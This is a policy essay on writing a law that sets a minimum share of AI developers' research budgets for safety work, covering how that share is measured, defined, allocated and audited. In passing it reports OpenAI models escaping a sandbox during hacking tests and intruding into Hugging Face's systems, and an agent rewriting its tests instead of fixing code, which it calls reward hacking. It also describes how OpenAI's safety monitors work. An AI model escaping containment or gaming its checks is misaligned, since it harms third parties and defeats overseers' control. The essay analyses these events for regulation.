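On the EconoTimes reading, the 12% does not measure safety work. The Bloomberg version uses a wider base, computing resources instead of research compute, and a narrower numerator, monitoring instead of safety work. A company's lobbyist could quote 12% while a critic quotes 4%, and both would have some support in published reports. A law that requires developers to publish the percentage should therefore make them publish the numerator and the base as well.

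A single week is also too short. EconoTimes dates the sample to 13–20 July. Large training runs start and stop, so a developer that could choose its own week would choose one between runs. If the hypothetical lab switched half of its non-safety research compute to serving customers for a week, safety's share of research compute would rise from 6% to 11.3% with no extra safety work.

### Counting people

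Headcount seems easier, since employers know whom they pay, and outsiders can attempt the count too. For a Bloomberg Opinion column carried by Mint, the London firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 373, about 3.4% of the companies' estimated total of more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of the 373.

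Glass.ai used a broad count that included staff working on security and on the effects of chatbots on users' mental health, fellows on temporary contracts, and people who take part in bug bounties, which are rewards for finding flaws. That could make the count too high for a law about catastrophic risk. It could also be too low, because public profiles miss people and researchers at these companies often have vague titles such as "member of technical staff".

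OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told the columnist that the numbers were too low but declined to supply better ones. xAI did not reply. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams, "not siloed into one function", and that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI. This is a fair objection to counting job titles, but it would be more persuasive with an alternative figure, which only Anthropic can produce.

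The objection would also apply to a headcount rule set in law. A developer that spreads safety work across many teams would report few dedicated safety staff, even if it did more safety work than a rival with a large safety department. The rule would reward that developer for creating a separate department. Counting hours would be fairer, but researchers would have to fill in timesheets, and their employer would decide which hours count as safety work.

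Headcount is also a weak guide to what a project achieves or costs. Mint points out that about a dozen people, in a company of roughly 4,000, formed the core of DeepMind's work on protein folding, which won the company's chief executive a share of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A small safety team with plenty of compute might similarly do more than a large one without it.

Automation makes staff an even less useful base. Soni reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working on research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. A staff ratio leaves these agents out because they are not employees and draw no salary. If the hypothetical lab replaced half of its other researchers with agents, safety's share of research pay would rise from 15% to 26%, even if the agents worked only on making models more powerful. A measure of research compute would still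 include the agents' work.

### A base that quadruples in a year

The base can also grow faster than a rule can be updated. Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's data-centre capacity grew from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 a year later. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the previous year's amount.

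Regulators often base a company's duty on last year's accounts, because those accounts have been audited. For AI developers, this would make the rule much weaker. One third of Anthropic's 2025 compute spending is $2.4 billion. Even if the company spent no more in the second half of 2026 than in the first, that would be less than 14% of its compute spending for the year. A shorter delay would only partly solve the problem. According to Gan, $5.56 billion of the first-half spending came in the second quarter, which leaves $3.39 billion for the first. A duty to spend one third of the previous quarter's total would have required only 20% of Anthropic's second-quarter spending.

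Using the current year's spending would avoid the dilution, but a developer would not know what it owed until the year was over. If it budgeted $4 billion for safety against planned research of $12 billion, and research spending grew to $18 billion by December, it would be $2 billion short. A law could require instalments based on a forecast and a final settlement once the accounts are ready, as tax authorities do for income that is hard to predict. Some of the settlement would have to be spent the following year, because hiring enough good researchers to use $2 billion takes time.

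Contracts for future compute would be a worse base. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic must book much of its capacity years before it knows what customers will use. The article cites a *New York Times* tally of up to $807 billion in agreements over the coming decade, some of them conditional. A statute should count compute when the developer uses it or pays for it.

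A rule based on compute has to specify whether to measure it in dollars, hours or operations. A newer chip does far more work in an hour than an old one, so a rule counting chip-hours would let a developer meet its quota by giving the safety team its oldest machines. Epoch AI adjusts for this by converting every chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used model, based on its maximum speed, though actual performance can differ. Dollars are easy to combine with salaries, but a developer that owns its chips would have to set an internal price, and could charge its safety team more than its other researchers for the same work.

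### Moving resources during the year

Some developers have moved resources towards safety without a law requiring it. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Anthropic also describes slowing down in its filing. The Indian Express reported that the company delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, and Gan notes that it has delayed releases and limited access to models so that safety measures could keep up.

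A pause can delay a developer by months without adding a dollar to safety research, so it does not count directly toward a spending ratio. But it may change the base. If the developer uses the idle chips to serve customers, research compute falls and safety's share of it rises. If the developer rents the chips and leaves them switched off, it still pays for them, so a ratio measured in dollars may not change. A regulator comparing two years would have to know what happened to the chips before treating a higher ratio as evidence of more safety research.

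Announcements of such moves can be as ambiguous as OpenAI's pledge. If the hypothetical lab said it was moving another 5% of its compute to safety, it might mean 5% of the $18 billion total ($0.9 billion) or 5% of the $10 billion for research ($0.5 billion). Safety's share of research compute would rise to 15% in the first case and 11% in the second.

### Which base to write into law

The research budget is the best main base for a rule meant to balance safety against capability research. It covers both chips and people, it is close to what Bengio and colleagues asked for, and it does not make a developer fund more safety research because it has more customers. However, developers decide what counts as research and what counts as product work. Total compute and total spending are easier to check, but using either would put the heaviest burden on companies with large customer businesses, and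 both can shrink when a cloud partner takes over those customers.

As a check, a drafter could require each developer to report its research budget alongside the whole group's total compute and operating expenses, and to explain any large change in the proportion between them. If research fell from 60% of spending to 40% in a year while the company kept releasing more powerful models, the regulator would have reason to check whether research had been relabelled as other work. The definition of research would need to include training runs for models the company intends to sell, contractors, compute used by AI agents, and research bought from affiliates or suppliers.

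The law should also set a separate minimum for safety's share of research compute. Otherwise, a developer could meet much of its spending quota with salaries while its safety researchers waited for chips. The two minimums need not be equal. In the hypothetical lab, one third of the research budget is $4 billion. If at least a quarter of research compute had to go to safety, the lab would spend $2.5 billion of the $4 billion on compute and could divide the remaining $1.5 billion between people and more chips as its projects required.

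## Deciding what counts as safety work

Even after a law fixes the research budget as the base, a developer can raise its ratio by counting more of its existing work as safety work. Suppose the hypothetical lab's $12 billion research budget includes $0.9 billion for dedicated safety research, $1.0 billion for monitoring models while they run, $0.5 billion for information security, and $0.6 billion for training that makes models both safer and more useful.

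| What the lab counts | Safety total ($bn) | Share of research budget |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated safety research only | 0.9 | 7.5% |
| Research and monitoring | 1.9 | 15.8% |
| Research, monitoring and security | 2.4 | 20.0% |
| Research, monitoring, security and safety-related training | 3.0 | 25.0% |

The lab does the same work in every row. If the law requires one third, or $4 billion, the lab falls $3.1 billion short under the narrowest definition and $1.0 billion short under the widest. The wording of one clause therefore changes the lab's shortfall by $2.1 billion a year, so drafters should expect a lot of lobbying over it.

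### What a developer might want to count

Research on alignment and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has the strongest claim to count as safety work. It deals with the problems that Bengio and colleagues listed, and few customers would pay for it directly. But "alignment" also covers ordinary product work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes training models to be honest about what they have done, which might help prevent a disaster and certainly makes them better coding assistants. A definition that names the field without saying which activities count would let a developer include product work along with the research.

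Developers also test whether a model could help someone attack a computer network or build a weapon. Without these dangerous-capability tests, they would not know which safeguards a model needs. When OpenAI concluded in August 2026 that its unreleased model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, it extended monitoring to all of Astra's tool use. But a developer that cared only about sales would still want to know how good its model is at hacking or biology, and signatories of the EU's Code of Practice have already agreed to assess such risks.

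The tests can also cause harm. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) describes how OpenAI models being tested for offensive hacking skills escaped their sandbox in July and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Under a loose definition, OpenAI could count the tests, the investigation and the repairs as safety spending. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) put the compute cost of the investigation at $4 million to $15 million. A developer should not get credit for cleaning up after its own accident, even though this amount is too small to matter to a ratio (at most about an eighth of 1% of the hypothetical lab's research budget).

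Information security keeps thieves from copying a model and keeps the model from reaching systems it should not touch. Both protections reduce risk, since a thief could strip out a model's safeguards. But any company with trade secrets worth billions would pay to guard them even without a mandate. A drafter might try to count only the work that contains the model, but the same work often serves both purposes. After the July breach, OpenAI cut risky jobs off from the internet, reduced access rights and ran continuous simulated attacks, all of which would hinder a human intruder as well as an escaping model.

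Content moderation means filtering harmful output and abusive requests, and banning users who keep making them. The definition in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) covers any effort dedicated to preventing or mitigating harm from AI systems, so it clearly includes moderation, as well as work on bias, privacy and offensive language. Counting moderation would give a developer credit for a large amount of money it already spends to keep its customers and obey other laws. Much of that spending also comes from serving customers, so a developer could add it to the numerator even though it is not in the research budget.

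Training that makes a model both safer and more useful is the hardest to classify. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* gives the example of an AI agent that has to fix a program until it passes its tests, and rewrites the tests instead. Researchers call this reward hacking. It could be dangerous in a more powerful system, but developers also have a commercial reason to train it away, because customers dislike paying for a model that does it.

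In September 2026 OpenAI described moving safety work "deeper into the model lifecycle". This is probably good for safety, but it makes the cost of that work harder to separate from other development costs. Even with an agreed way to divide the cost of a shared training run, someone must first decide whether part of the run counts as safety work. When Anthropic estimated its 6%, it classed compute as capability if it served both purposes equally. A company with a legal quota to meet would be tempted to class such compute as safety.

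### OpenAI's 20% for monitoring

The hardest case is the monitoring system that OpenAI announced in August 2026, which is estimated to use compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference, which means running a model, also takes up much of reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task many times and training rewards the good attempts.

Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorized access or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI requires the system for reinforcement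 learning and evaluations that involve tools, for all models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol.

Readers can easily confuse this 20% with the 20% of compute that OpenAI pledged to alignment in 2023. Xataka's Spanish-language headline states that AI companies already devote 20% of their resources to alignment problems, although the article explains that OpenAI did not claim this. If monitored inference made up a quarter of OpenAI's compute, monitoring would add about 5% to the total. OpenAI did not give the real proportion in its statement.

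There is a decent argument for counting the cost of the monitors as safety spending. They use chips that could otherwise train a better model, and OpenAI added them because its models had become dangerous. Constantin reports that the company says it will not bill customers for them. A monitor that catches an agent breaking into another company's network may also do more good that year than many research papers.

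On the other hand, OpenAI's spending on monitoring looks like an operating cost, because monitoring is a routine part of using its models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it misbehaved in new ways. The company restored limited access after adding evaluations, alignment training and monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it now monitors frontier models in most internal and external deployment.

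The lab's figures suggest that if the law counted monitoring as safety work, the lab could meet the one-third requirement without funding a single new research project. At OpenAI's rate, the lab's $1.0 billion of monitoring covers $5 billion of inference. Extending it to the $8 billion of compute that serves customers would cost another $1.6 billion and bring the lab's safety total, broadly defined, to $4.6 billion, which is more than the required $4 billion. Even if the law also added the $1.6 billion to the base, the ratio would be 33.8%, still above one-third.

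Counting monitoring would also penalize efficiency. If the lab's engineers could get the same protection for 5% instead of 20%, the $1.0 billion monitoring bill would fall to $0.25 billion, and the lab's ratio would drop by more than six percentage points. The lab would then have to spend the savings on other safety work or keep the expensive monitors.

Monitoring is therefore better treated as an operating cost, with a separate rule on which activities a developer must monitor. Without that rule, a lab short of $3.1 billion in qualifying research might cut its monitoring to fund that research. Research on better monitors could still count, since other developers could use the results. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, already talks about the two separately. In an interview quoted by the newsletter thezvi, he said the company had shifted compute "not just to alignment research, but also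 to these new monitoring systems".

### When safety work makes models more powerful

Even dedicated safety research can make models more capable, an effect called capability spillover. For example, a method for checking a model's long proofs could help people catch its mistakes, but a developer could also use the checks as a training signal to make the model better at mathematics.

Nobody has a good measurement of how much safety work also advances capabilities. *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project's August 2026 set of proposals for slowing AI development, assumes that spending 25% of a company's compute on safety would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% on capability research. Under that assumption, safety compute advances capabilities one-fifth as much as the same amount of capability compute.

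If all of the hypothetical lab's other research aims at capability, raising safety spending from $0.9 billion to $4 billion would cut capability spending from $11.1 billion to $8 billion, or 28%. With the 20-cent spillover, effective capability spending would fall from about $11.3 billion to $8.8 billion, or 22%. A spillover of that size would therefore reduce how much the rule slows capability research, but the rule would still slow it, and the safety research would be no less useful.

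A larger worry is that developers could present capability gains as safety progress. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) named this problem and tried to measure it. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 common tests of knowledge and reasoning, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. This combination captured about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.

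Ren and colleagues then checked whether models with higher capability scores also ranked higher on safety benchmarks, standard tests meant to measure safe behaviour. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical, and −100% that one was the reverse of the other. They called any correlation below 40% low. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average.

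| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
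| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. A developer could train a larger model and describe its higher scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA as an advance in safety, even though the model would probably also give more accurate answers about making weapons.

In deciding whether research counts as safety work, the measure it uses can matter more than its subject. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things it calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time. One common measure, the Brier score, is the sum of a calibration error and a second term that shrinks as a model gets more accurate. A model that is 90% confident in every answer and right 90% of the time has a calibration error of zero, and so does one that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time. But their Brier scores are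 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, where lower is better. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between the Brier score and accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

These correlations describe models, not research projects. A method that made a model more truthful without making it larger would still be an improvement, however strongly TruthfulQA scores correlate with capability. Ren and colleagues acknowledged that researchers can control for capability by testing a method on a fixed model, but they doubted that this practice would last once a benchmark became popular. They also had no results for areas without established benchmarks, such as transparency.

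Later work makes benchmarks look even less suitable for deciding what counts as safety work. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 newer models on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and labels the unsafe ones. The correlation between models' scores on R-Judge and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.71 on a scale from −1 to 1 under one R-Judge scoring method and only 0.16 under another. The second figure had been 0.85 when results were available for only nine models, so small samples can mislead. A program that labelled every record unsafe would have scored 0.69 on R-Judge's main measure, ahead of five of the 21 models with valid results.

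Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for risks that researchers had already identified, and 79% relied mainly on pass or fail rates, which ignore how bad a failure would be. They also warn that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm it does. A regulator that credited spending according to benchmark gains would be rewarding something only loosely connected to safety.

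### Four tests for qualifying work

A regulator could instead look at the work itself, but how much of the hypothetical lab's work counted as safety work would depend heavily on the test. In this example, the lab is willing to publish two thirds of its dedicated safety research and none of its monitoring, security or training work.

| Test | What the lab could count ($bn) | Share of research budget |
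|---|---|---|
| The work is on a closed list of research topics | 0.9 | 7.5% |
| The developer says the purpose is safety | 3.0 | 25.0% |
| The developer would not have done it otherwise | 0 | 0% |
| The developer publishes it | 0.6 | 5.0% |

A closed list is the easiest to apply, because a developer knows in advance what counts and an auditor only has to match projects to headings. But a single heading can cover very different work. "Adversarial robustness" includes resistance to both jailbreaks and deliberately confusing text, yet Ren and colleagues found that scores on ANLI, a benchmark of confusing text, had a correlation of 81.5% with capability, compared with −31.4% for jailbreak resistance. Lists also go out of date. One set of hard photographs may once have measured something distinct in image models, but scores on it now have a 97.9% correlation with ordinary accuracy.

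A test based on a project's stated purpose can adapt to new research, but it relies mainly on the developer's own account. Most projects have more than one purpose, and the developer knows far more about them than the auditor does. Ren and colleagues observe that people tend to accept work as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher did it. A company could exploit this by moving a capability project and its staff into the safety department. Auditors could look for project proposals written before the work began, but employees would soon learn how to word them so that the work qualifies.

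The test of whether the developer would have done the work anyway comes closest to the reason for the law, which is that developers spend less on safety than the public would want. Taken literally, though, this test produces the absurd zero in the table, because the lab already funded its safety research without a law. A careless rival that had spent nothing would get full credit for the same projects. The tax credit that Haykel describes has a milder version of this problem, because it rewards increases over the previous year.

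One way to decide what counts as safety work is to ask whether a developer interested only in profit would still pay for it. Such a developer would pay for most of its security and for training that customers notice, and probably for some monitoring, if only to avoid lawsuits. It would have much less reason to study how a future model might deceive its makers. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the companion post to *Safetywashing*, similarly advises researchers to concentrate on problems that bigger models will not solve anyway. An auditor could not answer the question precisely for every project, but a regulator could use it to decide which topics belong on a list.

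Publication is the only one of the four that does not require anyone to judge what the work is for, but it would exclude much real safety work. In 2024, Semafor reported that a Georgetown University count had classed 2% of AI papers as safety research, even with a broad definition that went beyond existential risks. OpenAI was not listed as a major contributor, although its chief executive was saying that more and more of the company thought about safety all the time. Either the company did less safety work than he implied or it did not publish what it did, and it is impossible to tell which from a count of papers.

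### The AI Futures Project's publication rule

The AI Futures Project has proposed the most detailed version of the publication test. Frontier companies would use at least 70% of their compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for capability research. This is one of four options the project offers for slowing AI development. The others are a temporary pause, a limit on the models that companies may use to automate research, and a cap on each company's estimated risk. The project credits the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger with the idea of a minimum for published safety research.

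Auditors with extensive access inside each company would check how it used its compute and whether it had published the code and results. They would not have to decide whether a project was safety or capability research. If a company used this compute to make its models more powerful, it would pay the whole cost and its competitors would benefit for free. A company could also meet the requirement by donating compute to outside AI safety nonprofits.

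A company could get around the 70% minimum by having a friendly customer use its models to produce training data, then buying the data back. The AI Futures Project would prohibit companies from buying AI-generated data or training on what their customers do.

For the hypothetical lab, whose compute costs $18 billion, the full version would be drastic:

| Use of compute | Now ($bn) | Under the proposal ($bn) |
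|---|---|---|
| Outside customers | 8.0 | 12.6 |
| Safety research | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Everything else | 9.4 | 0.9 |

The lab's other research compute would fall by about 90%. This is deliberate, since the aim is to slow capability research as well as fund safety. A legislature that wanted only more safety research could adopt the 25% without the 70%.

The safety minimum would start much lower, at about 5%, which the forecasters consider low enough to tolerate even if companies in effect wasted all of it on capabilities. The lab would have to use $0.9 billion of compute on safety research and publish that research. It now uses $0.6 billion and would publish only some of the work. Companies would publish all results by default, and all code except approved exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask the auditors to let them withhold more, case by case, but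 the auditors would have instructions to make sure that any capability progress was published. Once the arrangement was producing useful safety research without too much capability progress, the government would raise the minimum to about 25%.

The forecasters mainly worry that a company that must publish everything might run its safety experiments on older models and code, when the most useful experiments may need its newest models and production code. Stricter publication rules make cheating less attractive but may also make the research less useful, and the forecasters are unsure where to set the balance. They consider auditing a serious alternative to publication. Auditors would verify that the work was safety research, estimate how much the company's own models would gain from it, and adjust the minimum accordingly. However, this would require the kind of judgment that publication was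 meant to avoid.

Publication also has a drawback that a company's caution would not prevent. If the auditors insist on releasing capability progress, rivals in every country can use it. Detailed results from dangerous-capability tests could help attackers. Publication also would not stop a company from spending its quota on dull experiments that nobody reads, although the company would still lose the use of that compute.

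On the blog Planned Obsolescence, an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, argues that if companies opened all their research, outside scientists and rival developers could see for themselves whether a company was following a rule. The employee describes preparing a report on the risk of companies losing control of their AI. The evaluators had to justify their questions in advance, company lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what they had shared. The employee concedes that opening all research would destroy extremely valuable trade secrets, and the AI Futures Project limits its domestic proposal to safety research.

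### A definition that auditors could apply

The most practical definition would combine a short list of research topics with publication by default. The list could cover alignment, interpretability, methods for monitoring and containing models, and new tests for dangerous capabilities. Running monitors, protecting company secrets, moderating content and repairing damage from accidents would not count, but separate safety rules could require them. Training that also improves the product would not count unless the developer could show the extra cost of the safety part.

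A developer that needed to keep a result secret could ask auditors to review it privately. The auditors would have to judge the work's purpose, but only for withheld projects. The law could also limit how much of the quota a developer may fill this way. If the hypothetical lab could keep up to a third of its qualifying work confidential, it could count all $0.9 billion of its present safety research, provided the auditors accepted the $0.3 billion it did not publish.

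The regulator should review the list every year and remove topics that developers would now fund for profit. For example, training agents not to fake their test results might have belonged on a list in 2023. By 2026, companies were selling agents to write software, and their customers gave developers a good reason to fund that training.

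## Dividing shared costs and auditing the result

Many safety costs also cover other work, even when the list of qualifying topics is clear. One training run can make a model both safer and more useful, and safety researchers share data centres and managers with other teams. To calculate its ratio, a developer has to divide these costs, and someone outside the company has to be able to check the division.

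### One training run, four answers

Accountants call a cost joint when one payment produces two or more things at once. A sheep farmer, for example, gets wool and meat from the same flock. He can say what shearing costs, because he would save that money if he stopped selling wool. But he has to feed the sheep either way, so he can't calculate how much of the feed bill belongs to the wool. He has to choose a rule for dividing it, and several rules are reasonable.

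The hypothetical lab has this problem with the $600 million it spends on training that makes models both safer and more useful. Suppose all of it pays for one run, 20% of the training data is included for safety, and dropping that data would save $60 million. Under a primary-purpose rule, the lab assigns the whole run to its main purpose, so safety gets either nothing or $600 million. Proportional allocation gives safety 20% of the cost, or $120 million. The incremental method counts only the $60 million the lab would save by leaving out the safety data.

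| Method | Safety part of the run ($m) | Ratio if monitoring and security also count | Ratio if only dedicated research also counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary purpose (capability) | 0 | 20.0% | 7.5% |
| Incremental cost | 60 | 20.5% | 8.0% |
| Proportional allocation | 120 | 21.0% | 8.5% |
| Primary purpose (safety) | 600 | 25.0% | 12.5% |

The ratio varies by five percentage points, although the lab trains the same model on the same data in every row.

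Dropping a fifth of the data saves a tenth of the money because much of the cost does not depend on the amount of data. Engineers still have to design the run, reserve the chips and test the finished model. If each 1% of the data adds $3 million, the safety data accounts for $60 million, the other data for $240 million, and the remaining $300 million is shared. The incremental method assigns none of that $300 million to safety, while proportional allocation assigns a fifth. An equal split would also be defensible, since both kinds of training depend on the shared work, and it would bring safety's total to $210 million.

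A legislature therefore has to choose a method based on its effects. Proportional allocation is easy to check, but it also makes it easy for labs to inflate their reported safety spending. If the lab doubled its safety data by having a model write more, the run would cost $660 million and a third of the data would be for safety. The lab could then count $220 million as safety spending, $100 million more than before, after spending only another $60 million.

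The incremental method suits the purpose of the law better, because it measures what the developer gave up for safety. Doubling the data would add only the $60 million the lab actually spent. But the method depends on the cost of a run that never took place, so an auditor would need the lab's cost estimates with and without the safety data, dated before the actual run began.

It also gives developers a reason to keep safety training apart from the main run. If the same training would cost $150 million as a separate run, a lab short of its quota might choose the separate run to count $150 million instead of $60 million. That waste still seems a smaller problem than a primary-purpose rule, under which the wording of a project proposal could change the amount counted by $600 million.

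### Borrowing from government contracts

US accounting rules require a public company to report its total research and development expense, but they have no category for safety. An auditor can therefore approve the accounts without asking what any of the research was for.

The rules for US government contractors are a closer comparison. When the government pays a contractor's costs plus a fee, the contractor has a reason to assign too much of its shared costs to the contract, much as a developer with a quota would have a reason to assign too much to safety. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, lets the contractor divide a shared cost among activities in reasonable proportion to the benefit each receives. The contractor groups indirect costs, such as rent and management, into pools and divides each pool using a measure such as labour hours. It must also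 treat similar costs alike. For example, if it charges a contract directly for the quality inspectors who work on it, it cannot also bill that contract for a share of the inspectors who work on other contracts.

A developer would need similar rules for idle chips. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on research compute, of which $1 billion pays for idle time, and safety researchers use 6% of the rest, or $540 million. If the developer divides the idle cost in proportion to chip use, safety's share is $60 million and its total is $600 million. If it uses research pay instead, and safety staff receive 15% of that pay, safety's share rises to $150 million and its total to $690 million. Switching methods would therefore gain the developer $90 million of credit. Chip use is the better measure because it is closer to what causes the cost, and a developer should need the regulator's permission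 to change methods.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) makes the most relevant proposal for AI, although it addresses laws that apply only to models whose development used more than a set amount of money or compute. Such laws give developers a reason to report low totals. A spending ratio would likewise give them a reason to understate the base against which safety spending is measured, and also to overstate the safety spending itself.

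Casper and colleagues would count all of a developer's technical spending on a model, including spending on discarded versions and on other models used to help develop it. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. That figure left out the cost of R1, a more powerful model that DeepSeek used to train V3. Developers could estimate costs they cannot measure if they explained each estimate in an itemized report that auditors could check. The proposal leaves out human labour, so a law based on the research budget would also need pay records.

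Developers could exempt work that they do only to reduce risks to society, such as filtering images of child abuse out of training data, but they would have to justify each exemption. The lab could not exempt its $600 million run, because the run also serves other purposes.

### The records an auditor would need

An auditor should be able to trace a developer's published ratio back to individual jobs, people and bills. This requires a suitable chart of accounts, the list of headings under which a company records its spending. The law could require one heading for each topic on its list of qualifying work, one for shared costs and one for all other research, so that every dollar of the research budget is recorded under exactly one heading.

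For compute, the developer would attach a project code to each job before it starts. The software that assigns jobs to chips could reject any job without a code, and record how many chips each job used and for how long. This would work even for a company that, like Anthropic, runs everything on a single pool of chips, because the code is attached to the job rather than to the chips. It would also be more reliable than Anthropic's best-effort labels for one week, since staff would choose the code before they knew whether the company would miss its quota.

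The coded jobs and the idle time should add up to the compute the developer paid for. If its records accounted for only $9.1 billion of a $10 billion bill, the developer would have to explain the other $0.9 billion.

Staff would record their hours by project. Government contractors already do this, and government auditors sometimes arrive unannounced to ask employees what they are working on and compare the answers with their timesheets. Researchers would probably resent such a system, so a lighter rule could require timesheets only from people who split their time between qualifying and other work.

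Auditors should examine all the largest projects and a random sample of the rest. Suppose the lab reports 200 qualifying projects and has mislabelled 20. A random sample of 30 would have about a 97% chance of including at least one of the 20. But if the lab had mislabelled only one project, and that project cost $100 million, the same sample would miss it 85% of the time.

For each project they examine, auditors could read the original proposal, inspect the code and data, and find out who used the results. If the lab described a project as a study of deception but used the results directly in a coding product, the auditors would have reason to look more closely.

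A named officer should then sign the report. The government requires contractors to have someone at least as senior as a vice president or chief financial officer certify their indirect costs. For a safety ratio, the head of research should also sign, because a finance officer can confirm what a project cost but may not know what it was for.

### What monitoring compute can prove

A regulator would not want to rely entirely on the developer's own records. Lennart Heim and colleagues (2024), whose work Gan cites, found that cloud providers can see whether a job is training a model or running one. The two usually look different even without access to the customer's code or data. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, with constant traffic between them. Serving customers involves many short jobs, and the load rises and falls with demand.

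A cloud provider's records would also give auditors an independent figure for the compute a developer rents, which would make the base harder to understate. But auditors would have no outside provider's records to check for a developer that owns its data centres. The distinction between training and inference is also becoming less clear, because reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model.

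Monitoring the chips themselves could prove more. Gan also cites Yonadav Shavit (2023), who worked out how to verify compliance with rules on large training runs this way. Under Shavit's scheme, chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in their memory. The developer would keep a record of the data, code and settings it used, and inspectors could check that training with these would produce the model in the snapshots. They would also track who owns the chips, so that nobody could train a model on a secret stockpile.

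This evidence could confirm that the lab's $600 million run took place, and perhaps that the supposed safety data made up 20% of the total, but not why the lab included that data. Training a model to refuse requests for malware and training it to write better software use the chips in much the same way. Someone would have to read the data to tell them apart, and many projects would still be ambiguous. Monitoring also could not establish the $60 million incremental cost, because that depends on a run the lab never carried out.

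### Auditors and whistleblowers inside the company

The AI Futures Project would place auditors inside each company, who could answer more of these questions because they would have the same access as privileged employees. They could work for the government or an independent organization, and would see the complete record of every safety job, including anything the company was allowed to withhold.

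Embedded auditors could see how a company labels its projects, while auditors who visit once a year would have to reconstruct this from documents. But embedded auditors could also get too close to the people they work beside, especially if the company chose and paid them. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press outside risk assessors for favourable results and thinks it would be hard to build an institution that could resist. Auditors of a spending ratio would face similar pressure. The regulator should therefore appoint them, pay them from a charge on all developers, and move them between companies every few years.

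Employees are another source of evidence, since they usually know whether their project is capability research labeled as safety research. The AI Futures Project suggests that interviewing whistleblowers and protecting them legally might be enough to verify how much compute a company uses to serve customers, if the government is willing to impose harsh penalties. Whistleblowers would be less useful for dividing research between safety and capabilities. They can report that managers told a team to change its project codes, but two honest researchers could disagree about how much of a mixed project was for safety.

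### The audit after the San Bruno explosion

California's experience with gas pipelines shows how hard it can be to audit safety spending years later. In September 2010 a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) pipeline exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. The California Public Utilities Commission sets the rates PG&E charges its customers, which include money for maintaining and replacing pipelines. After the explosion, the Commission's safety staff hired Overland Consulting to find out whether PG&E had spent that money.

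In *Rebuttal Testimony of Gary Harpster* (2012), Harpster defended the audit he had managed. He said that between 1997 and 2010 PG&E spent $39.9 million less than the Commission had authorized for operating and maintaining its gas transmission and storage system, and $116.7 million less than authorized for capital projects. He also said that from 1999 to 2010 the business took in $435 million more than it needed to earn its permitted profit.

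PG&E's expert, Matthew O'Loughlin, reached the opposite conclusion. He calculated that the company had overspent on both. Brattle's *Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures*, a consulting firm's summary of its own study for the case, likewise states that PG&E's spending equalled or exceeded the authorized amounts. The capital figures show where the two sides differed:

| Capital spending, 1997–2010 ($m) | Overland | PG&E |
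|---|---|---|
| Actual | 1,616 | 1,617 |
| Authorized | 1,733 | 1,355 |
| Difference | −117 | +262 |

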